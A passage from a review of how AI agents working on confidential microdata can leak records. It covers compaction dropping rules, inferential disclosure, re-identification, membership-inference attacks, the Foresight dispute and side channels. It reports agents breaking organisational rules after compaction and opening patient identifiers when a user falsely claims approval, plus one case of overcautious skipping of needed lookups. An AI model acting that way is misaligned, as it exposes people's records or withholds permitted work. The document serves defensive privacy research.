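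No model broke a rule while the full session was in its context. After the session was compacted into a summary once, models broke a rule in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. To find out why, Chen had three other models judge 81 of the summaries. Agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 40% of the rules that were missing from it.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models have learned many of the general norms in training and can follow them without a reminder. Disclosure rules are mostly specific to one organisation. One environment may require at least 10 people per cell and another 5, so a model has no reason to assume either number.

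Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably makes the average look worse than it would with a longer limit. With a 300-word limit, the summaries kept 88% of the rules and agents broke 7%. With a 15-word limit, the summaries kept 23% and agents broke 28%. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that compaction leaves intact, but they rose by 50 points when the user had given the rule as an ordinary instruction. Relying only on a rulebook that the agent reads at the start of a session is therefore a considerable risk in a secure environment.

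Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in real sessions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions between people and coding agents, and 19% were missing from the next summary. The summaries omitted 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues think models write summaries to help them continue the task, and that prohibitions are not needed for that. They did not measure whether the agents then broke the missing instructions, so the evidence for violations comes from Chen's artificial scenarios.

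Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary is based on the one before. In a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

For an agent working with microdata, compaction could also remove the details needed to avoid differencing. "Mean income of patients with the condition: 50,000" is a reasonable summary of the first result from the invented file. But unless the summary records that the mean covered 12 patients of all ages, the agent can't tell that a mean for the 11 patients under 80 would reveal one man's income. Software outside the model would have to keep those details.

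### Accidental disclosure with honest users

Most approved researchers do not want to expose anyone, so tests with harmless requests are closer to their situation. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 synthetic tasks that each required an agent to combine results from two to five tools. The combined results also implied something sensitive that the task did not require.

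In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact entry showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job, which no single tool had revealed.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, and stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. This leakage rate rose from 78.7% when the task needed two tools to 93.4% when it needed five. Turning on reasoning in four of the models lowered leakage in their answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. However, in 11% of the runs with reasoning on, the conclusion appeared in the written reasoning but not in the answer, so checking only the answer would miss it.

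The 88.6% figure shows that models rarely withhold an inference that looks relevant, even when nobody needs it. It does not estimate how often this leakage happens in normal use, because Qiao and colleagues built every task around a sensitive conclusion. Adding privacy instructions or extra training reduced the leakage, but most of it remained.

The same habit could easily cause a disclosure in research. If a researcher asks why the mean income in the invented file is so high, the most helpful answer is that one man over 80 earns 270,000. The researcher may be entitled to know that, but could then paste it into a draft paper. Output checkers would have to spot the sentence among pages of text, because software that counts people in table cells would not find it.

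An agent may also identify someone when the user has not asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of small tables. One table in each pair was anonymised, and exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Depending on the type of clue in the tables, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, o4-mini in 25% to 50% and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%.

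Each of these rates comes from 20 cases, so a rate of 80% has an interval of roughly 58% to 92%. Ko and colleagues also chose innocent-sounding questions that nobody could answer from one table alone, so matching people across the tables was a natural way to proceed. An agent with only de-identified microdata would have no table of names to match against. The risk would arise if a researcher imported one, such as a public list of company directors to add information about firms.

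In a test where Ko and colleagues did ask for a match, agents had to find one person among 1,000 in Netflix data from only two film ratings with approximate dates and scores. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a method that specialists had designed for this purpose. Removing names therefore gives less protection than it did when an attacker had to know how to write a matching program.

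Some agents open identifying data that they don't need and then leave it out of their answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tests for this behaviour in 374,000 runs with 100 synthetic patients. The agents had separate tools for clinical information, laboratory results and personal identifiers. Five of the nine tasks, such as judging the stage of a patient's kidney disease, required no identifiers.

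Claude Opus 4.8 never opened the identifiers for those five tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 21% of runs when its instructions told it to gather everything available, but almost never otherwise. Without that instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus opened the identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of runs when the user asked only the clinical question, but in 43% to 76% when the user added that all use of the tools had been approved.

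Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of these needless accesses left no identifier in the final answer, depending on the model. Lahjouji and Colaco similarly note that, for agents in general, queries, retrieved rows and messages to tools can all contain data that the answer omits. The access did not clearly improve the answers, so with a hosted model, the identifiers would have gone to an outside company without a clear benefit.

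Lee and colleagues designed the claim of approval as an attack, but a researcher in a secure environment could make the same claim truthfully. Every project there is approved, but only for particular data and a particular purpose. A model that treats "this project is approved" as permission to open everything would ignore those limits.

Stricter instructions reduced needless access but sometimes blocked access that a task required. Under a policy that allowed identifiers only if strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups it needed for tasks such as confirming a patient's date of birth. Lee and colleagues then checked each of DeepSeek V4 Pro's requests for identifiers before the tool ran. A second model, given a clear rule about which tasks needed identifiers, blocked all the needless requests and 0.6% of the necessary ones. Checking requests against a fixed list of those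 tasks produced no errors, but only because the team had already classified every task. Secure environments do much of that classification when they approve a project, so they could give the agent only the approved files and columns.

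## Records remembered by trained models

Even if an agent can read only the approved columns, what it builds from them can disclose records. If a researcher wants a tool that predicts income or illness, the agent will train a model, and the model file may contain some of the records. Output checkers can't rely on reading the file, because it may hold millions of numbers in a machine-readable format. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warned that a model is not safe just because a checker sees nothing disclosive in it.

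### Models that contain their training rows

Some methods store records by design. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a patient's income by averaging the incomes of the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to keep the whole table. A support vector machine sorts people into groups and keeps the rows that define the boundary between them. In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues print the contents of a file for a model fitted to four observations, and these include the original data.

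Ordinary statistical models can leak records in the same way. In R, the standard regression function by default stores the rows it used inside the fitted object. An agent can safely export the table of coefficients, but exporting the saved object would release microdata.

Other models store no rows but can still reproduce them. Suppose an agent trains a decision tree to predict income from age for the 12 patients in the invented file. The tree splits the patients into groups and predicts each group's mean. The split that most reduces the error separates the man over 80 from the other 11, so the tree predicts his own income, 270,000, for anyone his age. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training data instead of a general pattern. Requiring at least 10 patients in each final group would prevent it here, much as a minimum count protects a table.

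A decision tree can also have hundreds of groups in which every patient has the same diagnosis. Each is a group disclosure, but Ritchie and colleagues consider it an open question whether any one of them matters when there are so many.

Neural networks have no groups to inspect. During training, software repeatedly adjusts their parameters, called weights, to reduce the error on each record. A rare record can have a large effect on the weights because no similar patients' records offset its adjustments. A patient with 40 admissions can also have a large effect, because they may appear in 40 rows and training then fits their details far more often than those of someone admitted once.

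### What an attacker can learn from a model

Membership inference means judging whether a person's record was in a model's training data, which can itself disclose confidential information. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who confirms that a politician's record was in the data learns that the politician has had cancer.

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a record and uses the model to infer the rest. A neighbour who knows a man's age, district and illness could try different incomes and see which one the model treats as most likely. Extraction recovers whole records, for example by prompting a generative model until it reproduces one. Ritchie and colleagues describe a related attack, model inversion, in which the attacker tries possible training data until they find some that would have produced the model's parameters.

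Many membership attacks use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a record. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p over the words or word fragments in a text, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it.

Some records, such as that of a healthy 30-year-old with normal blood tests, are easy to predict, so they have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them. A stronger attack, called LiRA, therefore trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which tests whether agents can carry out such audits, uses a simpler attack that can run from a command line. It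 acknowledges that this may understate the risk.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset) to answer questions about hospital records, in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data ("members") and 10,000 from data held back for evaluation ("non-members"), then ranked them all by loss, a measure of the model's prediction error.

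The true positive rate is the share of members that an attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. With the threshold set to flag 1% of non-members, the attack on Llemr flagged 1.46% of members. The table compares this result with an invented attack that identifies 100 members with certainty and gives no information about anyone else. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

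| | Attack on Llemr | Invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 146 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 100 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 59% | 100% |
| Accuracy over all 20,000 pairs | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| AUC | 0.539 | 0.505 |

The invented attack exposes 100 records beyond doubt, while the attack on Llemr gives only a weak hint about any record. But both look almost useless by accuracy, and the invented one looks even weaker by AUC. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate shows the difference because it counts only the attacker's most confident claims. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) criticises privacy researchers for focusing on AUC and average risk, which do not match how secure environments assess disclosure.

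Members are also rarer among the records a real attacker would check than in these tests, where they make up half. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 records, of which only 100 were in the training data. The attack on Llemr would correctly flag one or two members and wrongly flag 99 other records, so about 1.5% of its flags would be correct. The invented attack would find only one member on average, but any record it flagged would still be certain to be a member.

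### Attacks on models trained on health records

Llemr leaked little under this test, but the attacker did not need the exact training text. When Nemecek and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase the questions and answers, the attack flagged 1.59% of members at the same false positive rate. The test also treated each question-and-answer pair separately. An attacker with many pairs about one patient might get a clearer signal by combining the results.

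Other models leak far more. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compared attacks on language models fine-tuned on two medical datasets and a set of news articles. These are the true positive rates for one model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | Healthcare | MedInstruct | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.8% | 25.6% | 3.4% |
| Min-K%, which uses only the least likely words | 2.4% | 41.2% | 9.0% |
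| Comparison with a model trained on similar data | 1.0% | 14.2% | 41.2% |

The amount of leakage found depends heavily on both the training data and the attack. On the Healthcare model, the comparison attack flagged 1% of members, which is no better than guessing, so someone who tried only that attack would find no leakage. On the news model, the same attack found 12 times as many members as the loss attack. A secure environment therefore has to run several attacks on the specific model a researcher wants to release, and can't rely on published results for a similar one.

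Membership tests also don't measure how harmful the leaked information is. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, which generates sequences of medical codes instead of text. They gave it part of the record of a patient in its training data, after removing codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had it generate many continuations. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

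| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from demographics only | Flagged from 50 codes | Share of those flags that were correct | Share of diagnosed patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

In this test, someone with 50 entries from a patient's record, such as a former hospital employee, could sometimes have inferred a diagnosis the patient had kept private. A neighbour who knew only the patient's age and sex would have learned nothing. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) proposes judging every model by how much an attacker must already know and by what the model then reveals.

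A correct prediction does not prove memorisation, however. EHRMamba2 predicted HIV for one patient with a very low CD8 cell count, and Tonekaboni and colleagues accepted this as sound medical reasoning. They were more suspicious when it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little beyond a history of falls. But falls can be a sign of heavy drinking, so even this case is unclear. Retraining the model without that patient would show whether it still made the prediction.

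More reassuringly, *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such models, which produce artificial hospital measurements, preserve privacy. This is compatible with the other findings because leakage depends heavily on the model and its data.

### Weights, working context and saved memory

An agent that analyses microdata can retain a row in three places, each of which needs a different remedy.

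| Place | How a row gets there | How long it stays | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone trains the model on it | As long as any copy of the model exists | Train again without it |
| Working context | The agent's code prints it | Usually until the session ends | End the session |
| Saved memory | The agent writes a note about it | Across sessions, and possibly projects | Delete the note and any copies |

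Using a language model does not change its weights, however many times an agent reads the row of the man who earns 270,000. The row is only in the working context, the text that the model processes at each step. If the software summarises a long session to shorten it, the summary may include the row, but a new session starts without it.

Saved memory is riskier because it looks harmless. After the first project, the agent might write: "One man over 80 in this district earns 270,000. Exclude him from means." The note is useful for cleaning the data, but if another researcher later uses the same agent for a project approved for health records only, the agent will bring in an income that the researcher isn't approved to see. The note is in plain English, so nobody needs a statistical attack to recover the income.

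A secure environment can prevent this by giving each project its own memory, keeping it inside the environment and deleting it when the project ends. However, the agent must then relearn the quirks of the same files for each new project. Staff could let it keep notes about the method, such as "−1 means not applicable", after checking that the notes contain nothing about individuals.

Records can also move from the agent's context or memory into its weights. If someone fine-tunes the agent on its past sessions, any records printed in those sessions become training data. The new model needs the same tests as a model trained directly on the microdata.

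### Testing a model before release

The main British guidance is DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), which came from GRAIMatter, a 2022 project on how secure environments could release trained models. It recommends that researchers discuss the risks with the environment's staff when they apply, so that they don't spend months training a model that staff cannot release. Staff should then run a range of attacks on the finished model. Models that store records, and those with enough parameters to memorise them, need extra controls, such as training on aggregated data.

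Staff should also permanently withhold some of the data from the researchers. A membership attack has to compare training records with similar records that the model has never seen, and without a reserve the environment may have none. The reserve leaves researchers with less data, which is most serious in studies of rare diseases. Withholding a quarter of the 12 patients in the invented file would leave nine.

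Under the recommendations, environments should also have staff with machine learning expertise, charge for the attack tests, and consider outsourcing highly technical work. The recommendations also classify synthetic data as personal data, so an agent could not avoid these checks by training a generator and exporting artificial patient records instead.

The SACRO-ML software does part of this work. Its "safe" versions of common models check the researcher's settings before training, so an agent that asked for a decision tree with single-patient groups could correct the setting before using any computing time. After training, SACRO-ML runs attacks on the finished model, including LiRA.

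The early check takes little computation but only indicates the general risk of a set-up. The attacks test the actual model, but LiRA requires training many others for comparison. If one model takes 10 hours to train, 100 comparison models take 1,000 hours. Training that many is easy for a small decision tree but hardly feasible for a model trained on a whole country's records. A failed attack also doesn't prove that the model is safe, since a stronger one might succeed.

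*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends these checks to the whole life of a project. Its framework has six phases, from design to release, and 28 statements of what someone, such as the researcher or the output checker, must, should or could do. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be, so a low-risk model does not need every test.

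This saves effort but depends on judging how likely an attack is, and there is little evidence to go on. The framework also requires training for everyone involved. Naming who is responsible for each decision matters more with an agent, because it could choose the method, train the model and write the documentation in one afternoon without a person deciding any of it.

### Limiting what a model can reveal

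Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a result, can also apply to training. At each step, the software caps the influence of every record on the weights and adds random noise. This limits any membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 4, the limit rises to 55%, and above about ε = 4.6 the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the attack at that false positive rate. The formula also gives a minimum ε from an attack's results. One attack on the MedInstruct model found 41.2% of members, so that model cannot satisfy differential privacy with an ε much below 3.7. For Llemr, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.38, which a better attack could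 raise.

This method makes the model less accurate, especially for groups as small as the 12 patients. Training also takes more computing, and the software has to cap each patient's influence instead of each row's.

An operator can instead keep the model on its own server and let outsiders send questions. GRAIMatter recommends considering limits on such queries and having an outside party test them. The attack on Llemr required the probability of every word fragment, so a service that returned only answers would block it in that form. Other attacks need only the answers. Someone also has to pay to run the service for as long as people use the model.

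The strictest option is to keep the model inside the secure environment and release only findings about it. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for patient confidentiality, argues for this. Researchers would test the model's clinical safety inside the environment and publish what they learned, such as which patients benefit from a drug. A checker can assess such a statement, and other scientists can challenge it.

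Keeping the trained model inside the secure environment is the safest choice for the records, and it suits research that aims to explain something. But a doctor who wants a prediction for a new patient needs the model or a connection to it, and other hospitals could not test the model on their own patients. The environment also has to provide the computing power, which was a considerable task in the best-known British example.

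### The Foresight case

Foresight is a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a national version on de-identified records inside NHS England's secure environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023.

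The project kept both the data and the model inside the environment, and the companies that supplied the computing, Amazon Web Services and Databricks, could not see either. Ellershaw, a member of the team, says this required the environment's first cluster with multiple graphics processors. According to slides by Ellershaw (2025), the model and its predictions fell under the same data sharing agreement as the records, which were then available only for research related to Covid-19.

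The project announced the model on 7 May 2025. Within a month, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it that family doctors' records, collected for Covid research, were being used to train an AI model. RCGP (2025) reported that the committee wanted the project paused and wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that it would pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

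In July, medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner that a single line in a public register from 2020 could not properly describe a project that began in 2023. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the regulator found that NHS England was responsible for the data as its controller, rather than Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the national institute whose heart disease centre had arranged the researchers' access.

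The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and measured how well these predicted Covid-related outcomes. They had not yet asked to export any results when the pause began. This supports the official position that the model and its outputs had stayed inside the secure environment.

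medConfidential draws a different conclusion. If no results had left, it asks, what was the basis for the public claims about Foresight's benefits? Some of those claims concerned its potential, and NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the project, pointed to published results from an earlier version tested in two NHS trusts. Those results could support general optimism about the method. They could not show that the national model worked well for minority groups or rare diseases, which was a main reason for using everyone's records.

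medConfidential also says that the project never went to NHS England's independent advisory group on data. NHS England's case study refers to "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public. The preprint says that one author "coordinated approvals", which medConfidential takes as evidence that HDR UK made the decisions itself. The phrase could equally describe someone who gathered approvals from others. Still, the objection about independent advice is strong, because a new use of 57 million people's records is the kind of decision such a group exists to examine.

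The British Heart Foundation, which supported the project, called the data "anonymous", while medConfidential says it remains personal data. medConfidential's description is better supported, since the records were only de-identified. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by ZME Science, called protecting privacy in powerful generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and said such models should stay under strict NHS control.

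None of this shows that Foresight memorised a record, let alone leaked one. The dispute is about purpose and approval, which cannot be resolved by attack tests or secure servers. In February 2026, the government allowed a further use of the family doctors' data collected for Covid, which NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* limits to research with consent. That would not obviously cover a model trained on records from almost the whole population. HDR UK nevertheless lists Foresight among the foundations of the AI strategy that its trustees approved in December 2025.

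The pause also leaves the trained weights unchanged. If NHS England decided that the family doctors' records should not have been used, deleting them from the training data would not remove their influence on the model. The researchers would have to delete the model and train a new one without those records.

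## Leakage through prompts, logs, timing and files

An agent's session creates copies of records, for example in messages to a model provider, in log files or in a server's memory. Staff know to test a trained model because it leaves the secure environment only if someone asks to export it, but nobody asks to release these copies. They are side channels, meaning places where information can escape outside the outputs that a checker reviews.

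In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much a review of final answers misses. They gave pairs of agents 1,000 invented tasks in areas such as healthcare and finance, and counted a leak whenever a sensitive detail appeared where the task didn't require it. The final answer leaked in 27.2% of 4,979 runs. In another 41.7%, the final answer did not leak, but the agents' messages to each other or their shared memory did. A review of final answers alone would have missed about three-fifths of the runs that leaked. The five models tested date from 2024. The rate also depends heavily on the tasks, since a smaller test of common agent software found leaks in only 28% to 35% of agents' messages.

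### Rows sent to a model provider

Encryption protects an agent's messages to a hosted model only in transit, so the provider can read them, and so can anyone who gains access to the copies the provider stores.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, studied an agent that answers questions about de-identified hospital records. The agent finds four similar past questions, sends them to a hosted model as examples and runs the query that the model writes. These examples contain patient identifiers and other values that the new question doesn't need. Without protection, 78.5% of runs sent at least one such value to the model's provider.

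Li and colleagues put software between the agent and the model provider that replaces each protected value with a placeholder, such as "h7". When the model writes a query for patient h7, the software restores the real identifier before the query runs, then hides it again in the result. Deleting the values instead would break many queries, because the database needs the real identifiers. Li and colleagues tested this method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the hosted model.

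| Protection | Runs that sent a protected value | Runs in which the query worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 97.8% |
| Permanent masking | 0.3% | 59.3% |
| Placeholders for whole fields | 0.3% | 61.7% |
| Placeholders for the sensitive part only | 1.0% | 92.3% |

A query that runs can still give the wrong answer. When placeholders replaced only the sensitive part, the agent answered 84.2% of questions correctly with the DeepSeek model and 76.8% with MiniMax-M2.5. Replacing whole fields reduced these scores to 52.3% and 6.2%, because it also removed the parts of the examples that showed the model how to write a query.

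The method worked less well in a second test, where the protected values were search phrases from earlier shopping sessions. Leakage fell from 100% of runs to 7.1% with DeepSeek and 12.0% with MiniMax. A small local model had to find the sensitive text, and leakage with DeepSeek was 89.1% without guidance specific to this kind of data. Clinical notes are probably more like these search phrases than like tidy database fields. Only exact or slightly reformatted values counted as leaks, so a description that identified someone in other words would not be counted.

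*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) replaces file paths, names and passwords with placeholders that keep the format of each value, so that a path still looks like a path. It hid all 852 passwords and keys that the researchers had planted in test sessions, and agents completed 89.5% to 100% of a separate set of tasks, depending on the model. Replacing everything with generic labels reduced task completion to 2.5%. SlotGuard does not cover rows of data.

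Placeholders suit patient numbers better than incomes, because a model given only "h7" can't identify 270,000 as an outlier. They also wouldn't protect the man in the invented file if the agent's code printed both means, because the software searches for values taken from the records and a mean is a newly calculated number.

### An agent that never sees a row

A stricter design keeps all individual records away from the model. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which builds short checklists for predicting outcomes such as death in hospital. A language model reads descriptions of the columns and proposes rules, such as "the patient is over 65". Separate software tests each rule on the records and returns only aggregate results, such as how well the rule predicts the outcome.

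An agent can do useful work this way. Across eight tasks, AgentScore's checklists predicted outcomes with an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression.

The team also tested whether the agent's transcript reveals who was in the data. They simulated the procedure, without a language model, on pairs of datasets that differed by one patient, then trained an attacker to tell which dataset had produced a given result.

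| What the attacker sees | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.501 | 1.6% |
| Final checklist | 0.507 | 4.8% |
| Both | 0.509 | 5.5% |

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues conclude that leakage was low, which the averages support, but they say this is not a formal guarantee. As with attacks on trained models, a few people can be exposed even when the AUC is near 0.5, and the true positive rate of 5.5% is more than five times what guessing would achieve. The paper gives no margin of error for its true positive rates, so the excess could be due to chance. If it is real, most of it comes from the checklist, which an output checker would see anyway.

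The audit is weaker evidence about a real session, because a language model would add its own comments to the transcript. It also provides little evidence about small groups, because each of the eight datasets covered more than 8,000 patients and one person hardly changed any result. For a group as small as the 12 patients in the invented file, the tool would still have to apply minimum counts and compare results with earlier ones, or add noise, before answering the model.

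### Logs, error messages and temporary files

Programs log what they do, often including the values they worked on. System administrators and outside contractors may be able to read these logs, and so may other users if the permissions are too loose. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked 100 scenarios for each of five models. Sensitive details that the task didn't need appeared in tool inputs in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and in logs more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they appeared in tool inputs in 74% of scenarios and in logs in 85%. The logs included the model's written reasoning, which contained details that the model did not pass to the tool.

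Cleaning the logs afterwards may be too late. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) points out that a correctly authorised agent can copy a value into a query, a saved note or an audit log before any redaction runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues instead filtered agents' messages and notes as the agents wrote them. This reduced leakage through those messages and notes from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed details the filter removed.

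Error messages are harder to control because the agent doesn't choose their wording. In *Protecting confidential data when using AI coding assistants*, Smith, Roff and Brown give the example of a duplicate-entry error that prints the name of a fishing vessel. In a health file, the same error could print a patient number. Xia and Park describe a routine command that listed running programs and also printed an access key. The key then remained in the messages sent to the provider on later turns.

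Error messages can leak confidential information even if the agent develops its code on simulated data, as Smith and colleagues recommend, because it still has to learn why the code failed on the real records. The environment could return only the error type and line number, though the agent would then need more attempts to fix some faults.

An agent may save a temporary filtered copy of the records to avoid repeating a slow step, then leave it in a folder that another project can open. The environment can prevent this by giving each session its own folder and deleting it at the end. It can't delete the logs then, because staff need them in detail to check what the agent did. The logs should stay inside the environment and have the same protection as the microdata.

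### What a local model server keeps

Running the model locally removes the outside provider, but the local software makes copies too. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested four models with software commonly used to run them on personal computers, by putting a unique code in each prompt and looking for it afterwards.

| Part of the system | What an observer needs | Result |
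|---|---|---|
| Model loading | A way to supply a damaged or malicious model file | No failure in more than 12 million tests |
| Memory | A program running under the same user account | Prompts from 11 of 12 earlier users were still there |
| Stored files | A program running under the same user account | LM Studio kept readable prompts in a log; Ollama kept none |
| Serving interface | A valid login to the shared server | One user could restore another's saved session in 200 of 200 trials |

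The prompts stayed in memory because the software copies each one several times while processing it and doesn't erase the copies. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the software to clear some of them, which reduced the number of copies from 110 to 78. They could still recover prompts from as many users as before, because one surviving copy is enough to recover a prompt. After they stopped the server, they found no prompts in the areas of memory they examined.

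LM Studio logged prompts because of a setting that was on in the tested installation, and the prompts stayed readable in the log for days. Turning the setting off stopped the logging. The flaw in the serving interface affected llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, when its option to save sessions was on. The server checked that a user had a valid login but not that the saved session belonged to that user. After one user restored another's session, the model repeated the secret code in 126 of 200 trials.

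Response times also let other users of the server check whether it had recently processed a particular opening text. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a previous one, the server reuses its earlier processing and responds faster. For one model, the first word then arrived after 20 milliseconds on average instead of 786. Response times perfectly distinguished reused text from new text for all four models, even over an ordinary internet connection.

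These are consumer programs, and a data centre may use others, but the results matter for any secure environment in which several projects share a model server. A researcher approved only for earnings data could obtain health records from another project's prompts. Running a separate server for each project, and restarting it between sessions, would prevent most of this leakage. Staff should also turn off prompt logging and saved sessions. Given these results, the Danish rule against entering any data into the local coding assistant looks less excessive.

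### Data inside approved files

A file can contain data that it doesn't show on the screen, and anyone who receives the file can find it. An interactive chart usually stores the value behind every point. A chart copied from a spreadsheet into a document may bring the whole worksheet with it. Smith and colleagues also list notebooks, which store code with its printed results, so the first rows of a dataset may remain in the file after the agent has finished with them. File names and code comments can also disclose records. A checker who approves a script because it contains no tables could easily miss the comment "drop the man over 80, income 270,000".

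Smith and colleagues describe a case in which approved UK Biobank researchers accidentally published participants' data on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, along with their analysis scripts. They do not measure how often this happens. One participant could be identified in UK Biobank's data from a month and year of birth and the date of a single operation. This case differs from the listings on commercial platforms because the researchers meant to share only code. The mistake is easier to make with an agent that can upload a whole project folder with one command.

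The remedy is to export files that contain only what the checker can see. The environment can convert charts to ordinary images and tables to plain text, and delete the stored results from notebooks. An image of a chart is still unsafe if each dot represents a person, but the checker can at least see the dots.

### Timing and traffic patterns

Someone who can watch the network connection between an agent and a hosted model can learn something about their messages even though they are encrypted. *Whisper Leak* (2025) considers an internet provider, a government agency or another user of the same local network, who can see the size and timing of data packets but can't read them. Many services send a reply a few letters at a time, so packet sizes can reflect the lengths of successive pieces of text. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct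 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that major providers have since begun to group pieces of text and add padding. This weakens attacks that use packet sizes alone, but timing and request patterns remain visible.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested what these traffic patterns reveal about agents working in teams. The researchers used a single agent's traffic to identify the team's task from ten kinds, including clinical reasoning, coding and contract analysis. They were right in 66.5% to 78.0% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from the whole team, they were right more than half the time even without knowing how much data was sent.

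The observer in this test had examples of all ten tasks and knew that the answer was one of them. All the agents used the same small model. When the observer had learned from teams organised differently, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A real observer would face a much wider range of possible tasks and probably do worse.

The subject of a project in a secure environment is often public anyway. It would be more serious if message sizes depended on the records. If an agent prints one line for each matching patient, a message about 12 patients will be longer than one about 11. None of these studies tested whether traffic could reveal a count or a value in this way. The operator could rule this out by sending messages of a fixed size at regular intervals, but this would slow replies and increase the amount of data sent.

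### What the agent can control

An agent's conduct can prevent some of these leaks, but others happen in software that it can't change.

| Path | What the agent can do | What the builders must do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to a provider | Print column names and permitted summaries instead of rows | Keep the model inside, or limit what tools return |
| Logs and temporary files | Keep values out of notes and file names, and delete working copies | Restrict access, shorten error messages and clear folders |
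| Approved files | Remove comments, stored results and hidden data | Convert or refuse formats that can hide data |
| Local model server | Put fewer records in prompts | Separate projects and restart the server |
| Network traffic | Avoid printing one line per person | Pad and delay messages, or keep them inside |

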